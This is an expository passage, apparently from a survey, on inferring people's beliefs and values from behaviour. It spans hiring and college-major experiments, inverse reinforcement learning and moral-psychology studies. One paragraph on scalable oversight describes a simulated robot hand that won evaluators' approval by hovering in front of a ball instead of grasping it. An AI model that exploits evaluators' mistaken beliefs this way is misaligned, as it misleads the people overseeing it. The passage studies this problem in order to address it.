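The experimenters then told employers the true average scores of all six groups and showed them ten more profiles. The advantage of Indian workers fell by 1.07 cents, half of the original 2.14. In an analysis that compared offers made by the same employer, it fell by 1.65 cents from 2.02. The gap between men and women grew by 0.64 cents in the first analysis and 1.01 in the second, because employers had underestimated how much better the men had done.

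Bohren and colleagues conclude that inaccurate beliefs caused most of the original discrimination. The figures support this for nationality. But employers who fully accepted the new information and had no preference would have offered Americans slightly more than Indians, and a small advantage for Indians remained. Either employers did not fully believe the information or they had some preference for Indian workers. A second set of belief questions could have distinguished these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one. Employers may also have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see.

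### Why men and women choose different subjects

In the hiring experiment, the groups were the people employers judged. Zafar (2009), in *College Major Choice and the Gender Gap*, asked why two groups choose differently, which is closer to the problem of comparing communities. Among Americans who graduated in 1999–2000, 12% of men but 2% of women had majored in engineering. This gap could arise because women expect to do worse in engineering courses or to earn less afterwards, or because they want different things from a degree and a job than men do.

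Zafar surveyed 161 second-year students at Northwestern University, 92 of them women, when they had to choose a major. For each field open to them, he asked for the percent chance that they would graduate within four years, earn high grades, enjoy the courses, win their parents' approval, find a job, enjoy the work and be able to combine it with family life. He also asked about working hours, income and social status.

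He then fitted a softmax model of expected utility, like the one for the farmer. Students had stated the chance of each outcome, so Zafar only had to estimate the weights they gave to the outcomes, which he did from how they ranked the fields. Outcomes unrelated to money or status, such as enjoying the courses, explained about 45% of men's choices and more than three quarters of women's.

Zafar estimated how much of the gender gap came from beliefs and how much from preferences by replacing men's beliefs with women's one at a time and recording how the predicted choices changed, then doing the same with the preference weights. The model gave men a 10.4% chance of choosing engineering and women a 4.5% chance. Differences in preferences accounted for 60% of this gap, and differences in how much students expected to enjoy the courses accounted for another 27%. Expected earnings explained less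 than 1%. Giving women the same confidence as men in their academic ability would have closed less than 14% of the gap. But beliefs explained most of the gap in literature and fine arts, so the engineering result does not apply to every field.

The engineering figures call for caution because the survey excluded students enrolled in the university's engineering school, who were the keenest on the subject. The figures come from rankings by arts and sciences students, most of whom had already chosen not to study engineering.

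More generally, the shares depend on the order in which a researcher makes the replacements, as Zafar acknowledges. In the vaccination example, suppose one community has a p of 0.5 and a b of 10, so it accepts costs up to 5, while another has a p of 0.1 and a b of 5, so it accepts costs up to 0.5. The gap is 4.5. Changing the first community's belief to match the second's lowers its ceiling from 5 to 1, which suggests that beliefs explain 89% of the gap. Changing its values first lowers the ceiling to 2.5, which leaves 44% for beliefs. Both calculations are correct, so when two groups differ in beliefs and values at once, no single figure measures how much of their disagreement is factual.

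The study also shows that it can be hard to decide what counts as a belief. In 2009, Zafar treated a student's expected enjoyment of engineering courses as a belief, since the student was estimating a probability. The abstract of the published *College Major Choice and the Gender Gap* attributes the gap mainly to "preferences and tastes". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the student is forecasting her own tastes. If she has never taken an engineering course, her forecast may be wrong, and a term of engineering could change it without changing what she enjoys.

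Other surveys suggest that ignorance of the pay is not why women choose lower-paid subjects. In *Gender Differences in Choice of Educational Field*, Hansen, Kuhn and colleagues (2022) asked almost 20,000 college applicants about their expectations. The applicants associated subjects that mostly women study with lower earnings, but also with more satisfaction at work and a better chance of having a partner and children.

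### Changing a belief to see what follows

Measured beliefs can still mislead if they are correlated with unmeasured tastes. Suppose Ana loves economics, expects to earn 80,000 dollars a year from it and gives herself a 70% chance of majoring in it. Ben finds it dull, expects 60,000 and gives himself a 30% chance. Someone comparing them might conclude that the 20,000 dollars strongly affects the choice of major. But if Ana learns that graduates earn less than she thought, lowers her own expectation to 60,000 and still gives herself a 68% chance, most of the difference between her and Ben must come from something other than money.

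Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, ran this experiment on undergraduates at New York University. They asked students what they would expect to earn in each field and how likely they were to graduate in it, told them what people with each degree really earned, and asked again. In a simplified version of their model, the log odds of choosing one field over another are

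difference in taste + weight on earnings × difference in expected earnings.

A student's taste is the same before and after the news. Subtracting the first answer from the second removes it, and what remains is

change in log odds = weight on earnings × change in expected earnings.

The farmer's move to a drier valley served the same purpose, but here the researchers changed a person's beliefs instead of their location.

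Many students had overestimated or underestimated earnings, and they revised their expectations for themselves in sensible ways. Comparisons between different students, like the one between Ana and Ben, made earnings look much more important than they were. In the full model, a 10% rise in expected earnings in every year made a student only about 0.3% to 0.7% more likely, in relative terms, to choose a field. Tastes mattered most, especially among older students. Even so, by the students' own expectations, the information did them as much good as a pay rise of at least 5.6%, or about 3,700 dollars a year.

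"Taste" in this model covers everything the survey did not measure separately. It includes the cost of switching subjects, which may be why taste appears larger for older students. It also includes how much a student expects to enjoy the courses, which Zafar counted as a belief in 2009. A later study by Wiswall and Zafar measured some of what this model leaves in taste by asking students what jobs they expected each subject to lead to. Students expected humanities degrees to lead to jobs with shorter hours, more flexibility and greater security than degrees in economics or business, and these features influenced women's choices more than men's.

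### Giving people more of the same evidence

Researchers who cannot ask about beliefs have another option, which is to vary how much evidence people see. Return to the employer's cut-off, u + w(u − m), and suppose that applicants from group F need a score of 7.3. Now give the employer two scores for each applicant from the same kind of test. The employer has twice as much evidence about the individual, so w halves, and the cut-off on the average score falls to, say, 6.75. This gives two equations:

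- u + w(u − m) = 7.3
- u + ½w(u − m) = 6.75

Doubling the second number and subtracting the first gives a bar of 6.2 for group F. If the employer's bar for group M is 6, the employer has some distaste for F. This inference doesn't require asking anyone about F's abilities.

The method does not reveal what the employer believes. An employer who thinks F averages 4 and has a w of 0.5 would have the same cut-offs as one who thinks F averages 3.45 and has a w of 0.4. The added evidence also has to be of the same kind as the original evidence. If researchers showed a school record first and then added a test score, the employer might think records are more informative about one group and scores about the other, and the equations would no longer have a single solution.

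The calculation also assumes that people combine evidence as probability theory requires. *Non-Bayesian Statistical Discrimination* analyses hiring data in which about 40% of the gap between groups came from employers' correct use of group averages. Another 40% came from mistakes in combining information, including giving too little weight to evidence about the individual. The remaining 20% might reflect taste. If employers largely ignored a second score, the equations above would give the wrong bar.

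Beliefs are harder to tell from values when communities have structurally different world models. If a dispute is about how well a vaccine works, two large trials should count for more than one. But a community that thinks a goddess decides who falls ill may regard both trials as irrelevant. Its choices would then not change, and a researcher using these equations would mistake its belief for a fixed value.

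### Whether people report what they believe

Studies that ask about beliefs depend on honest answers. An employer who has just offered women less might claim to believe they are bad at mathematics to justify the offer. To check for this, Bohren and colleagues offered half of their employers substantial payments for accurate guesses. The average guesses for all six groups were nearly the same with and without payment, which suggests that employers had not made them up as excuses.

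The employers' answers imperfectly recorded their beliefs, though. The experimenters had told them that the average score was 36.95, yet their average guess for every group was below 35. Bohren and colleagues suggest that employers guessed low to avoid losing money. This bias would distort comparisons between groups only if it lowered guesses for some groups more than for others.

People are more likely to answer dishonestly when a question is about politics than when it is about mathematics scores. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked Americans factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually disagree, such as how the economy had fared under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, sharply reduced the gap between the parties. Some respondents had apparently been giving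 answers that favored their party instead of the answers they believed. But Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, let respondents look for information before they answered and found that payment narrowed the gap only modestly. Insincere answers evidently account for some of the measured disagreement, and how much depends on the question and the study design.

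Unpaid surveys may therefore exaggerate how much two groups disagree about facts, and a researcher who relied on them would attribute too little of the groups' disagreement to values. Paying for accurate answers has drawbacks too. People who distrust official statistics may still report the official figure if they expect the experimenter to pay for it. Someone with a stake in the event may do best to misreport, as the wife of the paralysed man did. And researchers can't pay for accuracy on questions that won't be settled to both groups' satisfaction, such as whether a deity causes rabies.

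Measured beliefs also cover only what the researcher asked about. Employers guessed average scores but not how much scores varied, and the cut-off formula shows that beliefs about variation can affect hiring too. A 2012 version of *Determinants of College Major Choice* makes the related point that, without further assumptions, stated expectations alone do not separate tastes from the other reasons for a choice.

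### When information changes more than one belief

Bohren and colleagues propose giving people information to tell an honest mistake from a belief that covers for dislike. The facts should change how mistaken people act, but not how people who dislike the group act. (The distinction itself is harder to draw when beliefs serve a person's values.) A change in behaviour is good evidence of a mistake, but a lack of change is harder to interpret because people may have no reason to trust the source. The Cumbrian farmers, for example, had good reason to doubt official assurances about their sheep.

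Asking about beliefs a second time, as Wiswall and Zafar did, shows whether people accepted the information, but not whether it changed only the belief it was meant to change. A student who learns that economists earn more than she thought may infer that they also work longer hours. Wiswall and Zafar could partly account for this because they had also asked about hours, marriage and a spouse's earnings.

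Bohren and colleagues also warn that telling employers about a productivity gap, even one smaller than they had imagined, could increase discrimination by making them think about the gap when they hire. The figures may also be misleading. Bohren and colleagues cite research on baseball in which minority pitchers expected umpires to treat them unfairly and changed how they played, which made their measured performance look worse than their ability. An employer who believed such figures would underestimate people's ability, even if the figures recorded their performance accurately.

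## Can an algorithm infer beliefs and values together?

Surveys and information experiments need people who will answer questions, but a preference learner often has only behaviour to learn from. People routinely infer both beliefs and wants from each other's behaviour. For example, someone who sees a colleague pat his pockets and turn back towards the office supposes that he wants his keys and thinks they are on his desk. Several algorithms attempt to infer both in the same way. Behaviour alone cannot separate beliefs from values, so the algorithms' designers have to supply extra information in advance, such as a list of possible biases or a set of tasks with known goals.

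### How people read a stranger's walk

Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's mental states *theory of mind*. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) treat this ability as statistical inference in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, which extends *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011). In their food-truck experiment, people watched a cartoon student look for lunch. The scene had two car parks and three kinds of truck, and the student could see only one car park from where he started. He might see a Korean truck there and still walk on to check the other car park.

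The model explains such a walk in three steps. It starts with a *prior*, a probability for each combination of belief and desire before the student moves. A planning model then gives the probability that a student with each combination would walk as he did. Finally, Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(belief, desire | walk) ∝ P(walk | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire).

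In an invented example with two trucks, the student's favourite meal is worth 10 to him, the other is worth 4, and checking the far car park subtracts 2. If he likes Mexican food best and thinks the Mexican truck is there with probability p, stopping at the Korean truck is worth 4 and walking on is worth 4 + 6p − 2. If he likes Korean food best, stopping is worth 10 and walking on is worth 8, because he would come back whatever he found. The softmax rule turns these values into probabilities of stopping and walking on. The four combinations of preference and belief start at 25% each.

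| Favourite | Believed chance of a Mexican truck | Probability of walking on | Probability of this combination after he walks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | 0.9 | 97% | 69% |
| Mexican | 0.1 | 20% | 14% |
| Korean | 0.9 | 12% | 8.5% |
| Korean | 0.1 | 12% | 8.5% |

After watching one walk, the observer is 83% sure that the walker prefers Mexican food and 77% sure that the walker expected to find it. The observer infers the preference and the expectation together, without having to settle either one first.

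People who watched the animations rated the student's beliefs and food preferences. The model's inferences matched their ratings closely, and more closely for preferences than for beliefs. When the student passes the Korean truck, finds a Lebanese one and turns back, both people and the model infer that he was hoping for a third truck that isn't in the scene.

The observer in these scenes already knows that the student wants lunch, knows the layout, dislikes walking further than he must and can be wrong only about which trucks have parked. If the student might also enjoy a stroll, the inference becomes weaker. The prior matters too, and more observations do not always reduce its influence. If two combinations of beliefs and values give every possible action the same probability, their relative odds under Bayes' rule stay the same as in the prior, however many actions are observed.

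### Adding temptation to the list

Evans and colleagues used the same approach for the walker who took a roundabout route to a vegetarian cafe. Their learner allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the utility of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If each step is a day and k is 1, someone who discounts hyperbolically would take 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, but would prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. A *naive* walker doesn't foresee that his preference will change as he gets closer to the doughnut shop, so he sets off for the cafe past the shop and gives in when he reaches it. A *sophisticated* walker foresees the change and takes the long way round.

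The learner considers walkers who differ in what they like, what they think is open, how they discount and how randomly they act. These traits are represented by numbers, each with a uniform prior over a limited range, and a computer program works through a grid of combinations. For the roundabout walk, the program returned several explanations. If the walker was sure that the noodle shop was open, he probably liked noodles a lot. If he thought it was closed, he might have liked noodles a lot or not at all, because his liking for them made no difference to his route. Similarly, if a community thought a medicine was unobtainable, we could not infer from its behaviour how much it would want the medicine.

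To test the learner, the researchers asked 71 people to explain one of two walks in their own words, without telling them what the walker knew. They sorted the explanations into four kinds. For each walk, the three kinds that were most probable according to the learner were also the three that people gave most often. False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation, to which the learner assigned a lower probability because it fits the walks only if the walker's utilities fall in a narrow range.

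But the walker was a cartoon, so it had no real beliefs to check the algorithm's inferences against. The agreement shows that the algorithm interprets behaviour as the human judges do, and Evans and colleagues call for other benchmarks. To infer beliefs and values from behaviour, they assume that their list of biases is complete and that the walker is rational apart from those biases and random noise.

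### Learning the terrain from the route

Engineers came to joint estimation for the more practical reason that demonstrations are incomplete. An expert shows good routes and leaves most of the terrain unexplored, so a learner has few examples of what happens elsewhere. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, noticed that the expert's choice of route is also evidence about the terrain. If the expert always goes round a forest, the forest is probably difficult to cross, even if nobody has recorded an attempt.

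They defined three sets of unknowns: the agent's rewards, the agent's beliefs about how actions change the state, and how actions really change it. Their algorithm adjusts all three to maximise the sum, over every recorded step, of

log π(a|s) + log T(s′|s, a),

where T now stands for the real transition probabilities. The first term measures how well the rewards and beliefs explain the action, and the second measures how well the real dynamics explain what followed.

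In principle, this setup separates what the agent believes from what is true. But in the test, the researchers assumed that the expert knew the true dynamics, so beliefs and reality had the same parameters. The test used a simulated traveller on a grid drawn from a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80% of the time over open ground and 30% of the time in the forest. Rewards depended only on the brightness of the ground and whether the traveller had reached the goal. The new algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations than two earlier algorithms to predict the traveller's behaviour well, and it kept its advantage when the researchers applied the estimates to a second map.

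This is the rational expectations assumption again, and it lets the second term inform the first. Without it, the traveller's beliefs appear only in log π(a|s), alongside the rewards, so a detour could mean either that the traveller thinks the forest is impassable or that they dislike trees.

### Beliefs inferred from tasks with known goals

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) reversed the order by inferring beliefs first. They inferred how a person thinks the world works from the person's actions in tasks with known goals, then applied this model of the person's beliefs to tasks with unknown goals.

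In the first stage, the algorithm holds the rewards fixed and looks for the transition probabilities under which the recorded actions would have been close to optimal. One task isn't enough, because if the person is steering a robot towards a door, the algorithm can explain anything they do by supposing they think every action leads straight to the door. That belief can't explain why they steer differently when the goal is a window, so using several goals rules out most of these degenerate explanations.

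Reddy and colleagues tried a second restriction, that the person expects only outcomes that some available action could bring about. Under it, someone might think that the left button moves the robot right, but not that it makes the robot vanish. The restriction made the estimates more accurate when the person's beliefs were fairly close to the truth.

The simulated user had badly wrong beliefs about a grid. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user knew the real dynamics, failed to recover the rewards. When the researchers gave it the beliefs they had inferred from tasks with known rewards, it recovered the user's rewards accurately. They also ran a version of Herman and colleagues' algorithm that estimated rewards and mistaken beliefs together. It did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Their own algorithm can also run without known rewards,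 but they report that learning the correct beliefs then usually becomes too difficult.

A study tested the first stage with twelve people, who played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave the researchers nine tasks with known goals. They represented a player's beliefs as settings of the game's physics, such as engine power and game speed. Players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm inferred that they were playing as if the game were slower than it was.

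The researchers then wrote a program that used these beliefs to help players. For each key press, it worked out where the player expected the craft to go and fired the thrusters that would take it closest to there under the real physics. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

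The assistance worked, but it is less clear that the algorithm had found the players' beliefs. A player who understands gravity but reacts slowly may also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too demanding. The study had no independent measure of the players' beliefs to decide between these explanations. It also did not infer anyone's values, since the players were all trying to land.

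### Values inferred through known beliefs

The opposite strategy is to supply the beliefs and solve for the values. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) infers how people weigh one type of mistake against the other from yes-or-no decisions they make without being sure of the facts. For example, suppose an inspector must decide whether to close a well that may be contaminated, and considers leaving a contaminated well open k times as bad as closing a clean one. The inspector should close the well when the probability of contamination exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + k), so one who closes wells above 20% has a k of 4.

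The paper proves that such preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. In the example, an inspector who saw only wells with a 1% or a 99% chance of contamination would act the same way for any k between about 0.01 and 99. Decisions about wells near the inspector's threshold reveal where that threshold is. The paper also shows that uncertain decisions can reveal exact preferences even when people decide suboptimally.

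This calculation requires the observer to know how the inspector interprets the evidence. If the observer reads a water test result as 20%, but the inspector distrusts the test and reads the same result as only 5%, then k is 19.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) extend the strategy to people who rate the work of AI systems. They start from an early experiment in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only moved in front of the ball, but the evaluators approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A learner that attributes the approval to what the hand actually did will reward hovering in front of the ball, but one that knows what the evaluators believed can attribute it to grasping.

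In the theory, an evaluator cares about a list of features and has a reward for each. The true value of a piece of behaviour is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its reward. The evaluator's rating is calculated with the same rewards, but with the features the evaluator *believes* are present. If the learner knows those beliefs, each rating gives one linear equation in the unknown rewards.

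Lang and Forré illustrate this with a child, Alice, who rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting twice the second rating from the fourth gives non-linear storytelling a reward of 2. Moral lessons must then be worth −1, which makes scariness worth 1 and rule-breaking −2.

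Lang and Forré use *ambiguity* to mean the differences in value that remain when the ratings fit more than one set of rewards. It disappears if the true features of every possible piece of behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator believed at some point, so the evaluator doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose a code reviewer misses a security flaw and never believes that any sample contains one. The ratings then fit a reviewer who hates flaws as well as one who loves them. Adding one sample in which the reviewer does notice a flaw fixes the reward for flaws, even if the reviewer still misses the first one, as long as the learner knows which flaws the reviewer saw.

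Lang and Forré admit that nobody can write down an evaluator's beliefs so precisely. They therefore prove that a different model can be used instead if it *covers* the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. One sufficient condition is that a linear formula translates the substitute's features into the evaluator's, for beliefs as well as for facts.

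Lang and Forré suggest taking these features from inside a large AI model. To imitate the evaluator's beliefs, developers could show the model only what the evaluator saw, prompt it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version. They call the proposal preliminary and did not test it. They don't know, for instance, whether a prompt that changes what a model writes also changes its internal features in the right way.

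### Small errors in the model of the person

All these methods can fail if their assumptions about the person are wrong. How badly they fail depends on the data and the size of the error. Lang and Forré's guarantee covers only exact models. They leave approximate models to future work, but their example shows what can happen when a model is not exact.

Suppose the learner is right about Alice's beliefs, except that it thinks she saw 2.5 units of non-linear storytelling in the fourth story when she actually saw 3. The equations still have a solution, but a different one.

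| Reward for | True value | Inferred with 2.5 in place of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking | −2 | 0 |
| Non-linear storytelling | 2 | 4 |
| Scariness | 1 | 3 |
| Moral lessons | −1 | −3 |

An error of one sixth in a single belief doubled one inferred reward, tripled two others and eliminated Alice's inferred dislike of rule-breaking. If the learner assumes that she saw x units, it infers a reward of 2 ÷ (x − 2) for non-linear storytelling, which is −10 when x is 1.8. The estimates are this sensitive because the second and fourth stories contain similar mixtures of the same two features. If Alice had instead rated a story with one unit of non-linear storytelling and nothing else, the same error of one sixth would have changed the inferred reward from 2 to 2.4.

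With four ratings and four unknown rewards, no ratings are left to check the model. A fifth story containing only a moral lesson would expose the mistake, because Alice would rate it −1 and the learner would predict −3. Researchers can guard against such mistakes by using varied examples and holding back some ratings to test predictions. This test cannot expose an error that the inferred rewards can fully offset, such as the wrong probability in the vaccination example.

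Leaving one bias off the list can also reverse a conclusion. In their last experiment, Evans and colleagues showed 50 people three walks by the same person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the vegetarian cafe. A learner that ignored temptation inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts and treated the third walk as noise. From the same walks, the full learner, which allowed for temptation, gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54% of the people thought so too. That probability rose when the researchers made very random behaviour less likely in the prior.

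### From one laboratory to different communities

A researcher who applied these methods to two communities would need each assumption to hold for both.

| Method | What the researchers supplied | What it would require of the communities |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian theory of mind | The scene, the goal of getting lunch and a prior | A prior that is fair to both |
| Evans and colleagues | A short list of biases | The same ways of departing from rational choice |
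| Herman and colleagues, as tested | Correct beliefs | No factual disagreement |
| Reddy and colleagues | Tasks with known rewards | Tasks that mean the same thing in both |
| Inverse decision theory, as the 2021 paper calls its approach | What the evidence implies | The same reading of the evidence |
| Lang and Forré | The evaluator's beliefs | A separate, accurate belief model for each |

The prior alone can determine how much of a difference between groups a learner attributes to beliefs and how much to values. In the vaccination example, the two communities had the same values, but the ministry knew only each community's ceiling, p × b, and A's was five times B's. Suppose a learner's uncertainty about p and b follows independent bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with variances v and w, and is the same for both communities. Its best estimate attributes v ÷ (v + w) of the gap on that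 scale to beliefs. If the variances are equal, it estimates that A's probability and A's values are each about 2.2 times B's. If v is four times w, it estimates that A's probability is about 3.6 times B's and A's values are about 1.4 times B's.

Known goals are a better basis for inference than a guess about the prior, but they are harder to find outside a game. Everyone who plays Lunar Lander is trying to land. A researcher could offer two villages bets on next year's harvest to learn what they believe about it, but the villagers have a stake in the harvest, as the paralysed man's wife had in his recovery, so their bets may not reflect their beliefs alone. The beliefs must also carry over from one task to another. They can in the game, because gravity is the same wherever the flags are, but a village's beliefs about rainfall reveal little about what it thinks of a vaccine.

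Structurally different world models cause more trouble for Reddy and colleagues' second restriction. An algorithm that uses the epidemiologist's model of what is possible would give zero probability to the Gujarati belief that a goddess can cause rabies without a bite. It would then have to explain people's behaviour with some other belief, or with a value they don't hold.

Lang and Forré's framework requires the least, because the communities don't have to agree about anything. The difficulty is instead in building the belief models. A prompt to think like a "typical" evaluator would produce a single model, which might describe only one community well, or neither. A large AI model may already have features that represent the goddess, since people have written about her, but a researcher would still need evidence of how strongly each community believes she is involved in a particular case.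 The most direct way to get that evidence would be to ask the communities, but joint inference was supposed to make asking unnecessary.

None of the experiments described here compared communities. Baker et al. and Evans et al. tested their models against people's interpretations of cartoon characters. Herman et al. used a simulated traveller, and Reddy et al. used simulated users and 12 players of one game.

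A suitable test would use two groups that differ in both beliefs and values, and whose beliefs have been measured separately. Researchers would give the algorithm only the groups' behaviour and its usual inputs, then compare the beliefs it infers with the measured ones. Zafar's survey of men and women choosing a major collected roughly the right kind of data.

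## How much of the disagreement between real communities is about facts?

The students and employers in the economists' studies faced narrow decisions with outcomes that a survey could list. Disagreements between cultures or political camps are harder to study, because researchers first have to find out which facts people think matter. Some researchers ask people to judge again under different factual assumptions. Others correct people's mistakes, give everyone the same facts, or analyze published arguments premise by premise. The choice of method partly determines how much of a disagreement looks factual.

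### Judging again under other assumptions

In *Ethical Relativity?* (1939), the psychologist Karl Duncker argued that people judge an act as they understand it, including its circumstances and likely effects, rather than in the abstract. One of his examples was lending at interest. When most borrowers needed money to live on, a lender who charged interest was profiting from their distress, and people condemned the practice. When borrowers began to use loans to run businesses, interest looked more like a share of the profits, and the condemnation faded. Duncker thought that the same values lay behind both judgements and that the meaning of the act had changed.

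Duncker's reasoning is the same as in the example of the society that will not eat cows, but he applied it to a real change of opinion. His account is still an interpretation of history, because nobody measured what medieval critics of interest believed about borrowers or asked them to judge a business loan. Also, if the "meaning" of an act includes everything that matters to the person judging it, any difference in values can be redescribed as a difference in meaning.

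The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators made the idea testable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* recounts that Turiel had found, from the 1970s onwards, that young children react very differently to one child hitting another and to a child wearing pyjamas to school. He proposed a definition of morality in which moral transgressions involve harm, among other things. If that is right, people who agree that harm is wrong can still disagree about an act because they have different beliefs about whether it does harm. Turiel called such beliefs *informational assumptions*.

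In *Judging social issues* (1991), Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb interviewed American high-school and college students about subjects such as abortion, homosexuality and pornography. The students disagreed about these much more than about killing or rape, and their judgements tended to match their assumptions. For example, those who condemned abortion usually thought that life begins early in pregnancy. In *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (1991), Cecilia Wainryb asked people to judge an act, then to judge it again supposing the facts were different. In one case, a father spanked his son for misbehaving. People tended to accept this if they thought children learn from a spanking, and to condemn it if they thought children don't. When she asked them to assume the opposite, many reversed their judgement.

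An advantage of this design over comparing different people is that the same person judges twice, so their values presumably stay the same. A reversal then shows that the belief was enough to change the judgement. But the second judgement is hypothetical. People may be poor at predicting how they would react if they changed their minds, or may give the answer that makes them look consistent. A reversal also doesn't show that the belief came first. Someone may have disliked spanking first, and then come to believe that it doesn't work because that belief supported their dislike.

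Rampy (2015), in *Intuitions or Informational Assumptions?*, found no effect of this kind. In one study, American liberals and conservatives answered questions about what matters morally while imagining that they were in the United States, in Iran or in no particular country. In another, they read about an American, Iranian or fictional government violating a minority's rights. Neither group's judgements differed significantly between versions. Rampy took this as support for the view that people judge intuitively and then produce informational assumptions to justify the judgement. But Rampy changed only the name of the country and left readers to draw their own conclusions from it, whereas Wainryb changed the one assumption on which a judgement seemed to rest. Most people would presumably condemn a government for violating a minority's rights whatever they believed about the country.

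### Condemning acts that hurt nobody

If moral disagreement comes from different beliefs about harm, people should stop condemning an act once they accept that it hurts nobody. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) tested this on 360 adults and children of high and low socioeconomic status in Brazil and the United States. Participants heard stories about offensive but victimless acts, such as using a flag to clean a toilet.

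College students at elite universities treated these acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, condemned them as moral wrongs. Among those who condemned them, emotional reactions predicted the judgement better than beliefs about harm did. Haidt and colleagues concluded that cultural norms, and emotions shaped by culture, substantially influence what people treat as moral. On this account, a student in Philadelphia and a labourer in Recife can agree about every consequence of cleaning a toilet with a flag and still disagree about whether it is wrong.

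Later interviews by Haidt and others seemed to make the point more strongly. The interviewer described a brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20% of participants said this was OK. After the interviewer rejected every harm the others mentioned, that rose only to 32%. Most participants still condemned the act, though they could no longer give a reason the interviewer would accept.

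All of this depends on participants believing the story's claim that nobody was harmed, and there is good evidence that many did not. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) cites work by Royzman and colleagues in which most participants refused to believe that the siblings' relationship had been unaffected.

Stanley and colleagues add that an act can be wrong because it was risky, even if it turned out well. For example, people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. In a survey of 238 Americans, those who thought harm had been more likely judged the act more harshly. The correlation was 0.64 for a story about cousins who have sex and 0.42 for one about a woman who eats a piece of human flesh.

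Such correlations could arise because people who find an act disgusting then imagine that it was dangerous. To test which causes which, the researchers had 636 people read about either three harms that might have followed or three neutral ways things might have gone differently. Reading about the harms raised the average judgement of wrongness from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the woman, on a scale from 1 to 7. So thinking about risk affects how wrong people judge an act to be, but the effect was small, and the woman's act already scored above 6 among people who had not read about the harms.

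The same paper contains evidence for Haidt's side. In two further surveys, condemnation correlated more strongly with disgust than with perceived risk in five of six stories. For the story about the cousins, the correlations were 0.80 for disgust and 0.61 for perceived risk. Stanley and colleagues do not deny that emotion plays a part, but they argue that earlier studies could not separate it from perceived risk, because people who feel more emotion also tend to report more risk.

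### Who is vulnerable to harm?

A more ambitious version of the harm account comes from Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, in *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions about who is Most Vulnerable*. They argue that liberals and conservatives have the same moral psychology, which condemns acts that seem to victimise someone vulnerable, and that the two sides disagree about who is vulnerable. (A later version of the work, Womick, Kubin and colleagues' *Moral Disagreement via a Universal Harm-Based Mind* (2025), was under review in September 2025.)

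They measured these *assumptions of vulnerability* by asking how far people agreed that a target was "especially vulnerable" to harm, mistreatment and victimisation. In the first of eight studies, 381 Americans rated 20 targets, including babies, frogs, corporations and God. People further to the left gave higher ratings to animals, criminals and civil rights leaders, among others, and people further to the right gave higher ratings to fetuses, God and corporations. Across the political spectrum, people thought it worse to hurt targets they rated as more vulnerable, and the strength of this relationship did not vary significantly with their politics. One would expect this result if both sides valued protecting the vulnerable but disagreed about who is vulnerable.

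Later studies grouped the targets into four themes: the environment, "the othered" (undocumented immigrants, Muslims and transgender people), the powerful (such as state troopers and corporate leaders) and the divine. Liberals saw a wide gap between the first two themes and the last two, and strong conservatives saw a much narrower one. The pattern appeared among 932 online participants and again among 1,832 religious Americans, though three-quarters of the second sample were women.

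The second study gives the clearest indication of how far assumptions about vulnerability explain moral disagreement, as the paper's title claims they do. Four hundred Americans judged six acts, including detaining illegal immigrants for long periods and burning the American flag. For the three acts that liberals mostly oppose, the standardised coefficient linking conservatism to condemnation was −0.47 before the researchers took vulnerability into account and −0.29 afterwards. For the three acts that conservatives mostly oppose, it fell from 0.39 to 0.26. Assumptions about vulnerability therefore account, statistically, for between a third and two-fifths of the link between politics and judgement in these scenarios. Most of the link remains, and Womick and colleagues acknowledge that compassion, attitudes to hierarchy and loyalty to groups may also contribute.

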